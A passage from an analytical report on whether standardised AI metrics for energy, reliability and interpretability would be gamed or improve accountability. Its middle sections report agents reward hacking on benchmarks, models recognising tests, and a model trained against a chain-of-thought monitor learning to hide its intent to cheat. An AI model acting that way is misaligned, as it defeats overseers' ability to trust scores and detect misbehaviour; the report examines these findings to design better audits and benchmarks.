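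A good grade for a data centre is therefore weak evidence that the models inside it use little energy. Suppose one model uses 1 Wh of computing energy per reply in an efficient data centre with a PUE of 1.1, and a second uses 0.3 Wh in a wasteful one with a PUE of 1.5. The totals are 1.1 Wh and 0.45 Wh, so the second model uses less than half as much energy despite running in the less efficient data centre. The rating would help a company choose where to run a model it had already picked. Even as a rating of buildings, the scheme has weaknesses that affect whether operators could game it.

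### A carbon measure for AI

The Green Software Foundation, an industry body, promotes a different measure, called Software Carbon Intensity (SCI). ISO and the IEC adopted the basic formula as an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031, in March 2024:

SCI = (E × I + M) / R

E is the energy used, and I is the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour on the local grid. M is a share of the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware, based on how much of the machine the software uses and for how long. R is the unit of work. Companies may not subtract carbon offsets.

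For example, suppose an agent uses one of a server's eight chips for six minutes to finish a job, and consumes 0.09 kilowatt-hours. Making the server emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and it will last 35,000 hours. The job's share of that is 2,000,000 × (0.1 / 35,000) × (1 / 8), or 0.7 grams. The rest depends on the grid, for which the Green Software Foundation gives approximate figures:

| Country | Grid intensity | From electricity | From hardware | SCI per job |
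|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 20 g per kWh | 1.8 g | 0.7 g | 2.5 g |
| Germany | 350 g per kWh | 31.5 g | 0.7 g | 32.2 g |
| Poland | 700 g per kWh | 63.0 g | 0.7 g | 63.7 g |

The same model doing the same job scores 25 times worse in Poland than in Sweden because Sweden's grid is cleaner. This difference is useful to a company that wants to cut its emissions by moving work to a cleaner grid, but it makes models harder to compare, so a buyer would also need the energy figure (E) on its own. The Green Software Foundation concedes that energy is simpler to verify and easier to compare across countries.

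An extension, SCI for AI, adds units of work for different kinds of system, such as a token for language models, an image for image generators and a completed workflow for agents. The token is the weakest of these choices, because emissions per token don't reflect how long a model's answers are. For training, developers can choose to report emissions per arithmetic operation, per training token or per parameter. If a developer doubled the size of its model and its emissions rose by half, its emissions per parameter would fall by a quarter.

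The ISO standard covers the basic formula, so it doesn't guarantee that these newer units are good ones. The Green Software Foundation acknowledges that companies report their own scores without independent checks, that chip makers rarely publish their manufacturing emissions, and that a score depends on whether a company uses the grid's average emissions or those of the power station that supplies the extra demand. The foundation presents SCI as a method companies could use for Annex XI, but the Act doesn't require it, and the eventual EU framework may be different.

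### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models from large developers. None of these laws requires a common metric for reliability, interpretability or energy use. They mainly address catastrophic risks and let each developer describe its own methods.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These rules could eventually produce a record of serious failures, but not a failure rate, because developers do not have to report how many tasks their models attempted.

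Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Its law is the first in any state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can establish whether a developer did what it said it would do. But even if two developers pass their audits, their results will not be comparable if one tests its agent with five runs per task and the other with one.

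## Would the metrics be gamed?

Once a metric decides who wins a contract or passes an audit, developers have a reason to raise the number by the cheapest means available. Gaming means raising a score without raising the property it stands for. The argument that it would happen has four premises:

1. A better score brings rewards, such as customers or investment.
2. A developer can raise the score without improving the property.
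3. Doing so costs less than a real improvement.
4. Nobody detects it, or not soon enough to matter.

If all four hold, honest developers lose business to dishonest ones. A defence only has to break one of them.

### Goodhart's law

The general form of this worry is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

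- **Regressional.** Picking the highest score also picks lucky errors. If true ability and measurement error vary equally across models, a model that scores 10 points above average is typically only 5 points better than average.
- **Extremal.** The score follows the property over the normal range but not at the extremes. Among similar chatbots, low energy use may well reflect good engineering, but the lowest figure for text generation on the AI Energy Score leaderboard belongs to distilgpt2, which is too weak for most jobs.
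- **Causal.** Somebody changes the score by a route that bypasses the property, as when a teacher drills pupils in exam technique.
- **Adversarial.** People with other aims respond to the metric. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

The regressional and extremal mechanisms do not require dishonesty, so a standards body should expect some distortion even from honest companies. The severity of the distortion depends on how far a score can diverge from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that optimising for the score is more likely to become useless or even harmful when very large gaps between the score and the goal occasionally occur. A benchmark on which a program can score 100% without solving anything has such gaps.

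### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into a score for each model. The leaderboard strongly influences the press and the industry, so developers benefit from a high rank.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that a few companies were testing many unreleased variants and publishing a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 variants before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10 over the same three months. Meta then entered the public leaderboard in second place, according to the paper's conference abstract.

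A company can raise its score by choosing the best of several variants, even if they are all the same model. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is right, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from this noise. If the margins of error of about 21 points are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high.

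The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected maximum. LMArena objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

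LMArena has the better argument about luck, but companies test different versions of a model, not identical copies. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of another model, both strong candidates by internal measures, the versions scored 1059 and 1097. If voters really prefer one version, new votes will not remove its lead. LMArena considers testing several versions useful because it helps companies find their best model. It is useful for a buyer who wants what the voters want, but much less so for one who needs a model to get refunds right.

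Singh and colleagues also trained models on data from the site. As the share of this data in the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The result shows that a developer can double a score without a comparable improvement elsewhere, but it does not show a gain on the live site because, as LMArena points out, ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

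Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending its own product. LMArena says that every company may test several variants and that its policy has been public since March 2024. If a company tests more than 10 variants at once, LMArena now plans to mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. The new votes correct for luck, but outsiders still won't see the scores of the variants that the company dropped. Willison objected that LMArena's first reply didn't address these hidden scores, which give companies a strong incentive to enter dozens of models. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting the number of private variants each company can test at a time, to three for example.

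### Agents that cheat without being told to

Companies have chosen which of their Chatbot Arena results to publish. On agent benchmarks, the model itself may find a way to score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, an automated auditor that searches benchmarks for exploitable flaws. It found 219 flaws in 10 popular agent benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Common flaws included answers that the agent could access and scoring software that it could influence.

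BenchJack was looking for flaws, so its results show how agents could cheat but not how often they do. The paper also cites real cases. The developer of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on the benchmark SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. METR found that two models from 2025 cheated in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

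*BAITBENCH* (2026) measured the tendency by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Seven frontier agents took them in 57.1% of runs, often while recognising that the result was invalid. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The tasks were synthetic and always contained a shortcut, so the rate on ordinary tasks could be much lower.

An audit also has to distinguish a shortcut that exists from one that changed a score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, require evidence that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the agent got credit for it. They measure the inflation as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. In one task, the agent had to design a sorting network, and the instructions mentioned that the best known design was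 public. The agent submitted the published design and got full marks. It broke no rule, but the score doesn't measure its ability to design a sorting network.

Shao and colleagues applied this method to 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. They found exposed shortcuts and reward hacking in about two-thirds of cases on two benchmarks, Frontier Science and AutoLab. Where they could compare scores, they found them inflated by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale that runs to 1. A language model made the initial judgements, which the researchers checked against the records of each run.

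Faulty benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks, though this figure is approximate because the auditor makes mistakes. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

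### What happened with cars

Carmakers have had to publish official fuel figures for decades, so their record shows what companies do when a standard metric matters commercially. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that drivers of new European cars used about 8% more fuel than the official figures in 2001 and about 39% more in 2017. Manufacturers produced much of this gap legally, for example by choosing favourable tyres and charging the battery fully before the test.

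Volkswagen broke the law by installing software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the high emissions by driving cars fitted with portable meters, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. The scandal has since cost the company more than €30 billion.

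Language models can sometimes recognise tests too. In Princeton's GAIA runs, some agents could tell from file paths that they were taking a well-known benchmark. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect tests, but a model could learn to behave better under test without its developers intending it.

From 2017, the European Union required road tests for nitrogen oxides, at first allowing 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Diesel cars approved under the later versions of these rules emit far less on the road. For fuel consumption, the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test instead of a road limit. In Germany, the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption fell to about 8% in 2018 under the new test but had risen to about 14% by 2022.

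New cars in the EU now record their own fuel use. For cars registered in 2021, the European Commission found that petrol and diesel models used about 20% more fuel than their official figures, while plug-in hybrids used about three and a half times their official figures, largely because drivers charged them less often than the test assumed. An official figure for AI energy use could be too low for a similar reason if it assumed short prompts and customers ran long agent sessions.

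The car record supports all four premises, but it also shows that independent measurement in normal use can expose gaming. Such measurement is harder with a closed model. A regulator can buy a car and fit a meter to it, but only the developer or its cloud supplier can meter the electricity a closed model uses.

### Certificates in the EU data-centre rating

Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, explains that the EU's planned A to G rating of data centres lets operators offset fossil power with renewable energy certificates matched to their electricity use over a whole year. Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year, half of it at night, when its grid burns gas. If the operator buys certificates for 100 gigawatt-hours of solar power, it can report 100% renewable energy while still using gas power at night.

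It is less clear how much the loophole affects the grade. Mereu reports that the grade depends on five measures, including clean energy. But Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, which describes the July 2026 draft, says that the letter grades cover only power and water efficiency and that energy sources appear separately on the label. If the final version kept that design, certificates would improve the reported energy sources but not the grade. The planned minimum standards are a bigger concern, because they would require 100% renewable energy, and Mereu warns that certificates might be enough to comply.

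Companies can also lobby for an easier rule. According to Linklaters, the March draft required certificates from the data centre's own electricity market zone, while the July draft accepts certificates from any connected zone and does not require time matching for the basic indicator. A separate, stricter indicator includes time matching. Eurelectric's *Delegated Regulation on a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) questions whether it is sensible to make matching compulsory for one kind of customer. This is a reasonable point about fairness between industries, but Eurelectric represents the companies that supply the certificates.

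An operator can improve its efficiency grade without certificates, even while using more energy. The grade is based on PUE, and an A requires 1.15 or less. Suppose the computers use 100 units of energy and cooling uses 20, for a PUE of 1.20. The operator then lets the rooms get warmer, which cuts cooling to 12 units but makes the servers' own fans work harder, so the computers now use 110. The PUE falls to 1.11, which earns an A, although total consumption has risen from 120 to 122.

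### How easily could developers game each property?

A company can make its model's energy use look lower by choosing a favourable measurement boundary or workload. Google's two methods gave 0.24 and 0.10 Wh for the same service, so switching from the first to the second would have cut the reported figure by more than half without saving any energy. A fixed protocol prevents this, but a developer could still tune its model to the known test, for instance by making it give very short answers to the test's kind of question. Energy has an advantage over the other two properties because whoever runs the model pays for the electricity, so real savings are worth money regardless of the label.

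**Reliability.** A model that has memorised the tasks gives the same right answers every time, which raises both accuracy and consistency. A model can also raise its consistency by refusing hard tasks. Suppose an agent always solves 80 of 100 tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others. Its accuracy is 90% and its outcome consistency is 0.80. If its developer makes it refuse the 20 hard tasks, its accuracy falls to 80% but its outcome consistency rises to 1, the maximum.

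An agent can even score points for accuracy by refusing to act. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a finding that agents passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing, presumably because the right response to some requests is to leave the booking alone. Such an agent would also be perfectly consistent and would never charge a customer the wrong amount. A benchmark should therefore publish the score of a do-nothing agent, so that readers can see how far a model's score exceeds it.

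The easiest way to game an interpretability metric is to produce explanations that people find plausible. If the metric is how highly users rate an explanation, a developer can train for ratings, and a clear but false explanation may score higher than a true but complicated one. Gaming would also be harder to detect here than for reliability or energy use, because there is often no known right answer to compare with. Developers currently have little reason to game interpretability, since no official score exists and few buyers choose a model by an interpretability score. A compulsory rating would give them a reason before anyone had a reliable way to detect it.

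### Training on readable reasoning

A developer that wanted good interpretability scores could train a model to write reasoning that passes a monitor's checks, which could make the reasoning less informative. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 runs, and a monitor that reads its chain of thought catches 16 of them. If the developer then penalises the model each time the monitor raises an alarm, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning the cheating, and training rewards both equally. If it learns not to mention the cheating, alarms fall from 16 to zero while the model still cheats in 20 runs, and the developer can no longer use the monitor to detect it.

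In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

OpenAI's policy is to try to avoid what Guan and colleagues call "strong optimization pressure" on chains of thought. It has a practical reason to keep to this policy, because it monitors chains of thought to catch misbehaviour in its own internal agents. But the policy does not define "strong", and outsiders cannot inspect the training.

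This kind of training would raise a score for how clear and complete the reasoning looks. In the example, it would lower OpenAI's g-mean², because that metric compares the monitor's verdict with independent evidence of cheating. A standard should use only metrics that make this kind of comparison, and under it developers should declare any training on the reasoning itself.

### Which defences work?

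Hidden and changing tests make it harder to raise a score without improving the property it measures, because a model can't memorise questions that its developer has never seen. Chatbot Arena's prompts are always changing, but companies could still enter many variants of a model and keep the best. The test's owner therefore also has to limit entries and publish every result. Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide part of their process.

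Test owners can also fix the shortcuts. When BenchJack's developers alternated attacks with repairs, the share of tasks open to cheating fell from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks, and reached zero on two of them within three rounds. This worked only for benchmarks without fatal design flaws, and an automated attacker can't rule out other shortcuts. Still, the process takes few enough resources that a standards body should require it before publishing any agent score.

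Scoring rules can remove the reward for guessing and for needless refusal. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and a refusal scores 0. A model with probability p of being right gains p − 3(1 − p) points on average by answering. This is positive only if p is above 75%, so the model scores best by answering when it is more than 75% sure and refusing otherwise. A model that refuses everything scores 0. The Brier score similarly rewards a model for reporting its actual confidence. The penalty has to suit the job, because a hospital might need a threshold of 99% and a brainstorming tool might need none. Such rules don't stop a model from scoring well with memorised answers, because its high confidence in them can be accurate.

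Measuring models in real use is a more direct way to counter gaming, because a company can't tune a product for the test if the test is its normal work. For energy, an auditor could meter the live service for a month and divide the energy used by the work done. For reliability, a buyer could check a random sample of completed jobs. The results would be less comparable, since one company's customers may send harder requests than another's. A sensible standard would rank models with a fixed protocol and check the rankings against figures from real use, as the EU now does with fuel consumption.

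Audits make detection more likely, and penalties make gaming more expensive. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion could gain €50 million in sales from a false figure. A fine of 3% of turnover, the AI Act's maximum rate for model providers, would be €300 million. On money alone, the fine would deter the company only if it thought the chance of being caught was above one in six. The data-centre scheme is weak on detection. Mereu reports that only half of the 770 centres required to submit figures did so this year, and Linklaters says that the draft leaves the question of auditing to a review due by the end of 2028. Euronews (2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament pressed the Commission in May 2026 over public access to environmental data on data centres. Such access would let outsiders look for suspicious figures too.

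For AI models, an auditor could send test requests through an ordinary customer account, so that the developer couldn't give them special treatment. Measuring energy use would still require access to the meters and a fixed method. Without a fixed method, a provider that reported only the energy used by its chips would be hard to fine, even if that figure was very misleading.

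## Would the metrics make developers more accountable?

A developer is accountable for a figure if it has to answer to someone who can impose consequences, such as a customer who can cancel a contract or a regulator who can issue a fine. Transparency only requires the developer to publish information. Suppose a company reports that its agent fails on 1% of tasks, but customers find that it fails on 5%. The company is accountable to those customers if they can claim a refund, but not if they can only complain.

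The argument that standardised metrics would make developers more accountable has five steps:

1. Developers publish the figures.
2. The figures are accurate.
3. Buyers or regulators understand the figures and use them.
4. Developers respond by trying to improve.
5. The property itself improves.

The argument works only if all five steps hold. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three.

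The third step depends on who the figures are for. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask which decisions a company's disclosures are supposed to inform. A grid planner needs a developer's total electricity use, while a bank needs the failure rate on loan applications, so a report written for one may be useless to the other. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes recommendations on disclosure and is a client of Allison-Hope.

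### What developers publish

The best evidence on the first step is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives AI companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report the latest results:

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
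| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated since 2024, but the scores of 58 and 41 are not directly comparable, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. Only seven companies prepared their own reports for the 2025 edition, compared with 14 the year before, and the researchers had to search for information about the other six. Individual cases are clearer evidence of a decline. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours for its model, but gave no figure in 2025.

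On energy, the index gives companies a point for disclosing how much the final training run used. A company can also earn the point without giving a number, by saying that its cloud provider has the figure and naming the provider. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned it, and ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt doesn't qualify because it measures use of the model rather than training. Wan and colleagues add that such figures can't show the total impact of a model's use, because most companies don't publish how much people use their models.

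Companies publish plenty of test results, but outsiders can rarely check them. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them, and none disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release, probably because high capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could help someone sue its developer. None of the 100 indicators specifically covers consistency or calibration, so a company could score 100 without publishing measurements of either.

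The scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes such differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. But the type of customer also seems to matter. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, more than twice the average for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. The evidence for a customer effect is weak, because only four companies sell mainly to businesses and one of them, Amazon, scored 39.

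The index has changed what companies disclose. In 2024, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and in 2025 their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after they saw and responded to their first results. Developers can therefore respond to a public score, at least when that only means releasing information they already have. Improving a model's reliability takes much more work. Taking part is also voluntary, and one company that declined in 2025 said its team was too busy.

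### Procurement clauses

A contract can make a published figure binding. Hugging Face's documentation for the AI Energy Score suggests that buyers ask each supplier, in a call for tenders, for the model's score or, if it has none, its estimated energy use on typical workloads, its carbon footprint and any outside checks.

The documentation also includes a suggested contract clause that requires the supplier to disclose the score or an equivalent, make "commercially reasonable efforts" to improve efficiency, and provide updated scores on request. If the supplier fails to disclose, or if energy use differs materially from the score, the buyer may treat this as a breach of contract.

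The clause would be hard to enforce as written. It does not define a material deviation, and it allows any "equivalent recognized standard", so two suppliers could report figures with different measurement boundaries. The star ratings are a poor basis for a contract because they are relative grades. A stronger clause would set a limit in watt-hours per completed task, name the protocol and state a tolerance, such as 10%. The buyer of a closed model would still need the right to have someone check the meters.

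Buyers can enforce a reliability clause more easily because they see the work. Suppose a supplier promises that no more than 1% of jobs will fail, and the buyer checks 300 jobs at random. If the promise is true, about three will have failed, and nine or more would fail only about four times in 1,000. The contract could treat nine or more failures as a breach. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure.

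There is little public evidence that buyers choose models based on energy or reliability figures. Hugging Face presents its contract clauses as examples and names no buyer that uses them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require independent audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, which suggests that this is not yet normal practice. Some companies may already use such terms in private contracts, which are usually confidential.

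### Restaurant hygiene grades

Other industries have a longer record of public ratings. In January 1998, after a television programme used hidden cameras to show dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with their hygiene grade. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, and a score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card immediately, while others left display optional for months.

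In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) used these differences in timing to estimate the effects. They had the results of every inspection from 1996 to 1998, tax records of revenue for 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions for all of California.

- **Customers responded.** Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by about 1% for those with a C.
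- **Scores rose.** Compulsory display raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Optional display raised them by 3.25 points.
- **Hospital admissions fell.** Admissions for food-borne illness dropped by about 20%.

The hospital result matters because higher scores alone don't prove that kitchens were cleaner. Inspectors may have become more lenient once a low grade could drive customers away. A change in the scoring criteria six months before the cards were introduced had raised scores by 8.1 points, almost twice the effect of compulsory display, presumably without any change in hygiene.

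Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader dispute the hospital result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They collected data for many more years and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, and that cases were already falling by 1998. That year, the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When they applied the original method to Southern California counties that had not changed their grading, they found much the same apparent effect.

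Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They accept that the difference is insignificant when they compare Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. This is possible, but it does not easily explain why illness fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles. The end of the outbreak, which researchers traced mainly to a single egg ranch, is a simpler explanation.

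The cards may still have prevented some illness. Ho and colleagues note in a working-paper version of the reanalysis that better research designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The case therefore supports the third step, that buyers use a clear rating, but leaves the fifth unproven.

### Surgeon report cards and appliance labels

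In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) studied the effects using national records from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. It found some benefit, because patients were better matched to hospitals. According to *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, NBER's summary of the study, more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases.

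But according to a University of Bristol summary, hospitals also performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and used less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Overall, Dranove and colleagues found that the cards led to higher spending and worse health, particularly for sicker patients, at least in the short run.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 riskier patients, the rate falls to 1% with no improvement in skill. The states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but a surgeon could still lower their rate by refusing patients whose extra risk the adjustment missed.

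Appliance labels have a more encouraging record. The European Union has required energy labels on fridges since the 1990s, originally with grades from A to G. The European Commission reports that about two-thirds of the fridges and washing machines sold in 2006 were rated A, and over 90% of those sold in 2017 were rated A+ or better. The old grades could no longer separate good products from average ones, so in 2021 the EU replaced them with a stricter A to G scale. In a 2019 EU survey, about four in five people said the label had influenced what they bought.

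The label doesn't account for all of these gains, because the EU also banned the least efficient appliances and manufacturers might have improved their products anyway. The two measures complement each other, since the ban removes the worst products and the label gives manufacturers a reason to exceed the minimum. AI models have no such minimum for energy use.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

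The three cases suggest five conditions for a rating to work, and AI meets them only in part:

| Condition | Example | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the seller can check the figure | County inspectors graded restaurants | Yes for open-weight models, rarely for the energy use of closed ones |
| Buyers see it when they choose | A card in the restaurant's window | Mostly not, since figures are spread across system cards and leaderboards |
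| Buyers want roughly the same thing | Every diner wants a clean kitchen | Largely true for energy and severe failures, less so for consistency and interpretability |
| Sellers can't improve their figures by avoiding hard cases | Surgeons could, and patients suffered | Only if the tasks are fixed and needless refusals cost points |
| The product stays the same after the test | A fridge does | Not for closed models, which developers can change at any time |

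The second condition is probably the easiest to meet. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the review site Yelp, which began showing hygiene scores that San Francisco had already made public. People's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. Adding an alert for the worst restaurants reduced intention to buy by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to get a second one. A cloud service that sells several models could similarly show energy per task and failure rates next to the price.

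The third condition is harder to meet. Leslie warned that a standard rating of health insurers would not work as well as the restaurant cards, because some people want the cheapest plan and others want the best care (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Buyers of AI differ in the same way, which is another reason to publish separate figures instead of a single grade.

### Three objections

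**A good score can lead a company to deploy a model too early.** Suppose an agent fails on 50 of 1,000 tasks and a human reviewer catches 45 of the failures, so five reach customers. A new version fails on only ten. The company concludes that it no longer needs the reviewer, and all ten failures reach customers, twice as many as before.

The reply is that companies already deploy models based on capability scores, which contain even less information about failures. With a reliability figure, a buyer can at least set a limit, such as five failures per 1,000 for unsupervised work, which this agent would not meet. But this works only if somebody sets the limit and can enforce it, and publishing a failure rate without a limit could well make things worse.

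**Common metrics draw attention to whatever is easy to count.** The surgeon report cards counted deaths after operations but not the harm to patients who never had one. For AI, energy use is much easier to measure than interpretability, so a developer under pressure to improve its scores might neglect interpretability research. However, developers already concentrate on what is easy to count. Twelve companies publish capability tests, while four publish risk tests. Adding reliability figures would broaden what they report. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking only the ones a company has selected. This would help, but it would make results from different auditors harder to compare.

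**Testing costs favour large companies.** If one run of an agent costs 50 cents, the 30,000 runs needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 cost $15,000. A large developer could easily afford this, but a start-up with $300,000 in revenue would spend 5% of it on a single test. Audits would add staff time and legal fees.

Disclosure alone does not seem too expensive for small companies. In the transparency index, the start-ups Writer and AI21 Labs scored 72 and 66, while Google scored 41. Start-ups averaged 36 and established firms 46, however, so size may still matter. The cost of testing is a better argument for matching requirements to risk than for having none. A start-up that sells a writing assistant, for example, does not need to prove a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A public body could also run the basic tests itself.

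### What independent verification adds

Independent checks could help with the second step, ensuring that the figures are accurate. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency is not enough, because many important details are confidential and companies should not assess themselves. They propose that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, verify developers' claims about safety and security. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from more demand for this work.

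The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the highest level, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to soon reach level 2, which requires more access to confidential information. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

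These audits would cover unreliable behaviour but not energy use, which is outside the four kinds of risk in the proposal. The access an auditor needs for a closed model depends on the property:

| Figure to verify | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate | An ordinary customer account, a budget for test runs, and a record of which model version answered |
| Energy per task | Electricity readings from the servers, logs of the work they did, and the data centre's overheads |
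| Monitorability | The full chains of thought, independent evidence of what the model did, and details of any training on its reasoning |
| Results of tools that read a model's activations | The activations themselves, or a secure way to run the tools on the developer's machines |

An auditor does not have to repeat every test. Suppose a developer publishes 100 results and has inflated ten of them. An auditor who repeats 20 chosen at random has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. The developer would have to commit to all 100 figures before it knew which ones the auditor would choose.

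Developers can give auditors access without handing over the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers about technical alternatives. One is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that could let a developer prove that a particular model produced a result without revealing the model's parameters. Another is to repeat a sample of the computation and check that the results match.

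Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they check. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may fear losing the client over a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose a body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

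Full independence is difficult in such a small field. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that it received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These donations were unrestricted, and Transluce took no revenue from the companies themselves. Publishing the percentages lets readers judge the conflict, but an evaluator that gets over a third of its income from people with a stake in the companies it may assess is less independent than a publicly funded one.

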